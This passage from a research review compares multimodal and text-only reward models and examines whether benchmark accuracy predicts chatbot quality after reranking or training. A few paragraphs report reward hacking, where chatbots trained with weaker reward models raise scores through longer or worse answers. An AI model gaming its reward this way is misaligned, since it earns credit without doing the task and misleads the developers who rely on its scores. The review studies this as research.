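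For this reason, they recommend using separate reward models for text and images and choosing between them based on the prompt. Averaging the scores of their two multimodal reward models gave 85.8 percent on RewardBench, and adding the text-only Qwen3 model raised this to 88.3 percent. But a third model of any kind might have helped, so this doesn't show that the added model had to be text-only.

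*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* gives some evidence that making a reward model multimodal does not reduce its accuracy on text. Its multimodal model, IXC-2.5-Reward, shares its underlying language model with the text-only InternLM2-7B-Reward. The paper reports a RewardBench score of 88.6 percent for the multimodal model, but the model's four category scores average 88.1 percent. The text-only model scored 87.6 percent, and its difference from either figure is within the margin of error.

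The two models have similar averages, but their scores in individual categories differ widely. IXC-2.5-Reward scored 14 points higher than the text-only model on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs and 8 points lower on ordinary chat. On RM-Bench, it scored 8 points higher on safety and 16 points lower on mathematics. The comparison shows that a multimodal reward model can match a text-only one overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding images, because different training data could account for these differences.

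### Two reward models tested on text and images

IXC-2.5-Reward was trained on text, image and video comparisons. The text came from public datasets such as UltraFeedback, SHP and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. For many of the new image comparisons, the developers used existing reference answers as the chosen answers and generated the rejected ones with their own chat model. They used GPT-4o or an automatic check to determine which generated answers were worse. They also removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer, so that the model wouldn't learn to reward length.

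*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a scalar reward model on about 190,000 comparisons, roughly 70 percent of them with images. The data include a public set of text preferences, human judgments of answers to science and mathematics problems, and AI-labelled image pairs from LLaVA-Critic and RLAIF-V. The paper first trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the multimodal comparisons, then adds the text comparisons.

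Before the final training, a preliminary reward model scored the public data. If a chosen answer scored poorly or barely beat the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a replacement. This makes it clearer which answer is better, but could also teach the final reward model to recognise GPT-4o's style.

The table gives overall accuracy on both benchmarks. The last two models are general models prompted to act as judges.

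| Model | VL-RewardBench | RewardBench (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 73.1% | 90.1% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 48.0% | 82.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, prompted | 57.0% | 78.8% |

All four scored 17 to 34 points higher on text than on images. Skywork-VL-Reward and the prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B share a backbone, so the difference between their scores roughly measures what training on preferences adds. It was 25 points on images and 8 on text, where RewardBench left less room for improvement. The error rate fell by nearly half on both benchmarks, from 52.0 to 26.9 percent on images and from 17.9 to 9.9 percent on text.

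By that measure, training helped about equally with text and image comparisons. The image gain may be overstated because RLAIF-V overlaps with VL-RewardBench. The prompted judges' scores are also uncertain, since Qwen2-VL-7B scored 60.0 percent on RewardBench in *Skywork-VL Reward* but 83.8 percent in the IXC-2.5-Reward paper.

### Training on text before images

Developers could collect fewer image comparisons if reward models can learn much of what they need from text. *RoVRM* (2024) found that a reward model trained first on text preferences needed only a few image comparisons to adapt to visual tasks. However, training on 20,000 text comparisons gave better results than training on 40,000.

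Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, tested the idea on a larger scale with a generative judge. They started from InternVL3.5-8B and trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons, then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 more, rewarding it for naming the preferred answer.
2. They took about 20,000 image and video comparisons, replaced the pictures with captions from GPT-5, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The resulting model judged each captioned pair several times. They kept a confident explanation that agreed with its majority verdict and trained the model to reproduce it from the picture itself.
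3. They used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

The table shows the effect of leaving out individual steps. The baseline is a generative judge trained only on the multimodal comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | VL-RewardBench, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
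| All three stages | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Without training on captions | 73.2% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Without the final image stage | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Leaving out the text stage lowered macro accuracy by 7.1 points, more than any other change. Leaving out the final image stage lowered it by 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points for such differences. The comparison slightly overstates the value of text preferences, because the version without the text stage was also not given the initial training in how to write out its reasoning.

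The text stage added 12.7 points on general requests, 4.8 on hallucinations and 4.0 on reasoning. This fits the BaseReward results, in which models learned useful standards of judgment from text-only data but remained weak on hallucinations.

Wang and colleagues also made a version of VL-RewardBench that replaced the images with GPT-5's descriptions. After training on captions, their best model scored 75.5 percent on this version, and the finished model scored 75.9 percent with the images. This is an unusually close comparison between text and image input because both tests used the same pairs and labels. It suggests that judging from an image is little harder than judging from a good description of it. But the two models had different training, and GPT-5 may have described details that the smaller model would have missed in the image.

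### The comparison nobody has made

Replacing an image with a description changes the input but not the labels, which came from people or models that had the image. Labelling might also differ for text comparisons. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 10 annotators compare 100 pairs from each of eight tasks. Agreement was 73.2 percent for text and 62.5 percent for questions about images, with reported spreads of ±2.1 and ±7.3 points respectively.

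If these are rates of agreement between two annotators, the accuracy ceiling is between 73 and 84 percent for the text pairs and between 63 and 75 percent for the image pairs. Images would then lower accuracy by making the labels less consistent, as well as through the reward model's errors in perceiving them. When the annotation process included written critiques and suggestions, agreement was 74.1 percent for text and 70.5 percent for images, which closed two-thirds of the gap between the two. Much of the disagreement about images may therefore come from how people label them. The remaining gap may not be due to the images either, because the prompts differed between tasks.

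*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the same three annotators and the same guidelines for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The annotators wrote criteria for each prompt and labelled which answer met them better. But the text and image prompts came from different datasets, different models produced the answers, and the criteria changed from prompt to prompt. The researchers also discarded 15 percent of the remaining examples because the annotators' preferences conflicted, which would hide part of any difference in annotator agreement between text and images.

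A matched experiment could use questions about photographs, with a detailed written description of each photograph. One model would write two answers to each question. For each pair of answers, some annotators would see the photograph and others only the description, all under the same instructions. Each annotator would judge some pairs with photographs and others with descriptions, but never the same pair twice. With at least two labels for every test pair in each version, researchers could estimate the two versions' accuracy ceilings separately.

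They would then train two reward models from the same multimodal backbone, one with photographs and one with descriptions, using the same number of pairs and the same training recipe. Testing both models on both versions would separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the test data. If accuracy was lower with photographs but annotators agreed as often as they did with descriptions, the likely cause would be the model's perception. If agreement also fell, less consistent labels would explain at least part of the drop.

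The researchers would need about 3,300 test pairs per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference near 75 percent accuracy. They would need fewer if they compared results pair by pair. With two labels for each test pair and 10,000 training pairs per version, they would need about 33,000 labels in total. These would cost roughly $10,000 at the rate of about 30 cents each that Sun and colleagues paid for LLaVA-RLHF. The experiment would not cover text comparisons with no visual counterpart, such as a choice between two drafts of an essay.

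## What held-out accuracy predicts about reranking and training

More accurate reward models tend to produce better chatbots, but a lead of a few points is too small to rely on. In one experiment with human voters, 5 extra points of accuracy corresponded to the chatbot winning about 53 percent of comparisons instead of 50. For images, one study found that a judge's accuracy closely predicts how well it picks the best of several answers, and another found no such relationship. The two studies tested different kinds of judge on different kinds of answer, so they can both be right.

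### Human votes on the trained chatbots

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Its human-preference test uses votes from Arena's users, who don't know which models wrote the answers. The test has 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 leading models, and the accuracy figures leave out ties. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model, matched 66.6 percent of the votes. A combination of general models prompted as judges matched 68.6 percent. Always choosing the longer answer matched 59.8 percent, which was better than 5 of the 13 reward models.

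To find out how accuracy relates to results after training, the researchers used nine of the reward models to train copies of the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They trained one copy on each resulting dataset with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from Arena users. Each Arena score in the table has a margin of error of about 10 points.

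| Reward model | Votes matched | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (original chatbot) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
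| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure that Frick and colleagues calculated from the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker prompt categories. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

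The effect is small, though. A straight line fitted to the figures in the table rises about 4 Arena points for each point of accuracy, so a reward model that is 5 points more accurate would give a chatbot about 21 more Arena points. On Arena's Elo scale, that chatbot would win 53 percent of comparisons against one without those extra points.

The correlation of 0.77 is also based on only nine reward models, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The two Athene models, which share some developers with the benchmark, have the highest accuracies and the highest Arena scores. Without them, the correlation between the two columns of the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Among the other seven, InternLM2-20B-Reward was 2 points more accurate than OffsetBias, but the chatbot trained with it scored 27 points lower.

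Other measures were worse predictors of chatbot quality after training. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse chatbots. A reward model's ability to reproduce Arena's ranking of the 20 models had almost no correlation with chatbot quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked them nearly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it matched only 56.6 percent of individual votes, and the chatbot trained with it was no better than the original.

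### Similar accuracy, different chatbots

Human votes are too expensive for large experiments, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models in place of people. They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset with different shares of the labels swapped. Each of the ten in turn set the standard, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement a chatbot gained from a substitute:

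share of gain = (G_substitute − G_start) / (G_standard − G_start)

G is the average score that the standard model gives the chatbot's answers. If G is 1.0 at the start, 3.0 after optimizing for the standard model and 2.5 after optimizing for the substitute, then the substitute achieves 1.5 points of the 2.0-point gain, a share of 75 percent.

The correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench pairs was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Substitutes with similar accuracy still led to quite different gains. The most informative test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N, and good answers with middling ones for PPO. PPO moves a chatbot further toward high-scoring answers, so mistakes among the better answers matter more.

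*R-Align* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including the human-preference test from Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same chatbot with reinforcement learning. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the other's performance collapsed. The chatbot trained with RRM-32B had learned to earn higher scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

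Reward hacking often involves length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a chatbot trained with a 7B reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model. A higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better chatbot in these experiments either.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be poor for training. Suppose a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Best-of-N would still pick the best answer because it uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning would be very slow because good answers score barely higher than bad ones. The spread of scores also depends on which chatbot wrote the answers, so different chatbots may need different reward models. *RewardBench 2* recommends building the reward model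 and the chatbot from the same line of base models, because training results can be much worse otherwise.

Models with similar accuracy on pairs can also differ in how well they find the best of several answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities, using labels from GPT-4. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 66 percent of pairs correctly and Mixtral-8x7B ranked 67 percent correctly. When they had to rank one answer above every answer in a list of worse ones, Gemini succeeded 30 percent of the time and Mixtral 49 percent. Results on these lists predicted best-of-N performance on other benchmarks better than accuracy on pairs did.

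### General judges on exam questions

The strongest evidence that accuracy matters for images comes from VL-RewardBench. Li, Wei and colleagues had two multimodal models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each write eight answers to every MMMU-Pro exam question. Six general models then judged the answers in pairs to pick the best one. Judges with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench improved the exam results more, with correlations of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's. GPT-4o's choices raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 35.7 to 52.5 percent.

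With six judges, the confidence intervals run from about 0.58 to 0.99 and from 0.40 to 0.99. The two tests also overlap, because some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro. A judge that can solve an exam question can pick the answer that matches its own solution, so the correlation may largely reflect how well each judge solves exam questions.

*Agent-RewardBench* (2025) found an even higher correlation, 0.981, between judges' accuracy and how well they guided an AI agent through 100 web tasks. It used only five judges, from the small Phi-3.5-vision to GPT-4o. Neither study tested scalar reward models.

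### A reward model trained on altered captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, describes scalar reward models trained without human preference labels. The researchers froze all the weights of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model. They took the model's internal vectors from a layer below the top, averaged them over the words of the answer, and trained a linear head to turn this average into a score. For the smallest model, the head has only 2,048 weights.

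The chosen answers in training were captions for web images, and the rejected ones were mostly altered copies. In about two-thirds of the pairs, only details such as colours, numbers and positions changed. In a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence, for example, the fence might become blue. Length and style stayed the same, so the head had to learn from the facts. The other pairs used shuffled sentences, endings from other captions, or captions of other images. The researchers used labelled comparisons only to choose the layer.

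The largest version scored 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 percent for GPT-4o in the original study. To test what such scores mean, the researchers trained two heads on different parts of the caption data, which they divided using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. One head trained on pairs in which the alteration clearly lowered the CLIP score, and the other on pairs in which it barely changed the score. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and many captions are longer, so some alterations in the second group differed from those in the first only in coming after that limit.

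The two heads averaged 60.3 and 59.7 percent across five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, effectively a tie. On VL-RewardBench, the first head did better on hallucination pairs (78.4 versus 72.0 percent), while the second did better on reasoning pairs (63.4 versus 56.8 percent). A developer who compared only the Multimodal RewardBench averages would have missed these differences.

The researchers then used the 2B and 8B heads for best-of-N, choosing among 16 answers from Qwen3-VL models with 2 or 8 billion parameters. Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which head would choose better. On the same five categories, the 8B head was 65.8 percent accurate and the 2B head 60.2 percent. On 500 hard questions about photographs, the 8B head chose better among the smaller model's answers (76.2 percent correct, against 74.2 for the 2B head) but worse among the larger model's (74.0 percent, against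 77.6). These gaps are small for 500 questions, so they show no clear relationship between accuracy and choosing well, but they don't establish a reversal.

The researchers measured the share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, a metric called CHAIR. The share was about 37 percent for the models' default captions and about 40 percent for captions chosen from 16 with the 8B head. Perfect choices would have lowered it to 8 percent.

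A third kind of head did better. The researchers trained it on 3,462 pairs of the models' own answers, using answer keys to label answers to questions and CHAIR to label captions. It reduced the share of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. Its accuracy fell even on that benchmark's hallucination pairs, from 76.9 to 68.8 percent.

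CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measure, so the result shows that the captions mention fewer absent objects, but not necessarily that they are more truthful or useful. Some benchmark scores rose, although the abstract reports that the scores fell. The new head scored slightly higher on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and a 4B version that continued training from the altered-caption head improved from 68.0 to 69.0 percent on VL-RewardBench. Better selection therefore does not necessarily conflict with higher benchmark accuracy.

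### Why both results can hold

The general judges in the VL-RewardBench study probably differed far more in ability than the linear heads, which all use frozen versions of Qwen3-VL. Correlations tend to be higher when ability varies widely. The Arena experiment fits this pattern, since its correlation depended heavily on the two most accurate reward models. Accuracy can help separate strong judges from weak ones and still be of little use for choosing between two similar reward models.

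Benchmark pairs also often contrast answers from different models or contain an inserted error, whereas best-of-N compares several answers from one model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tested this difference by planting altered captions among the real ones. Every scorer ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93 percent of the time, but the heads still couldn't identify the most truthful of the 16 real captions.

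Training a head on a model's own answers helps because the model's mistakes follow patterns. If a model often mentions a nonexistent dog in its captions of street scenes, a head trained on those captions can learn to penalise that mistake. This improves the choice among that model's captions but may not help on a benchmark where other models make different mistakes.

Some errors barely lower a reward model's accuracy on pairs but matter much more when a developer selects the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's answers are bad ones that the reward model scores above everything else. Only about 2 percent of random pairs would include one of these answers and one ordinary answer, so these errors would lower accuracy by 2 points at most. But choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers would yield a bad one 15 percent of the time, and choosing from 64 would do so 47 percent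 of the time. Conversely, a reward model that often misorders poor answers loses accuracy on pairs but can still find the best answer.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so it can make such errors worse, as it did with LLaVA-RLHF's weak reward model. But Yang and colleagues used their multimodal reward model, which had high benchmark scores, for reinforcement learning and report much better open-ended answers, with no loss on standard multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

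Improvement after training isn't always due to the reward model's choices. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, one round of DPO on pairs picked by the 8B head reduced the share of captions with absent objects from 44.6 to 39.0 percent. Training on randomly labelled pairs of the model's own answers reduced it to 41.2 percent, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the reward model.
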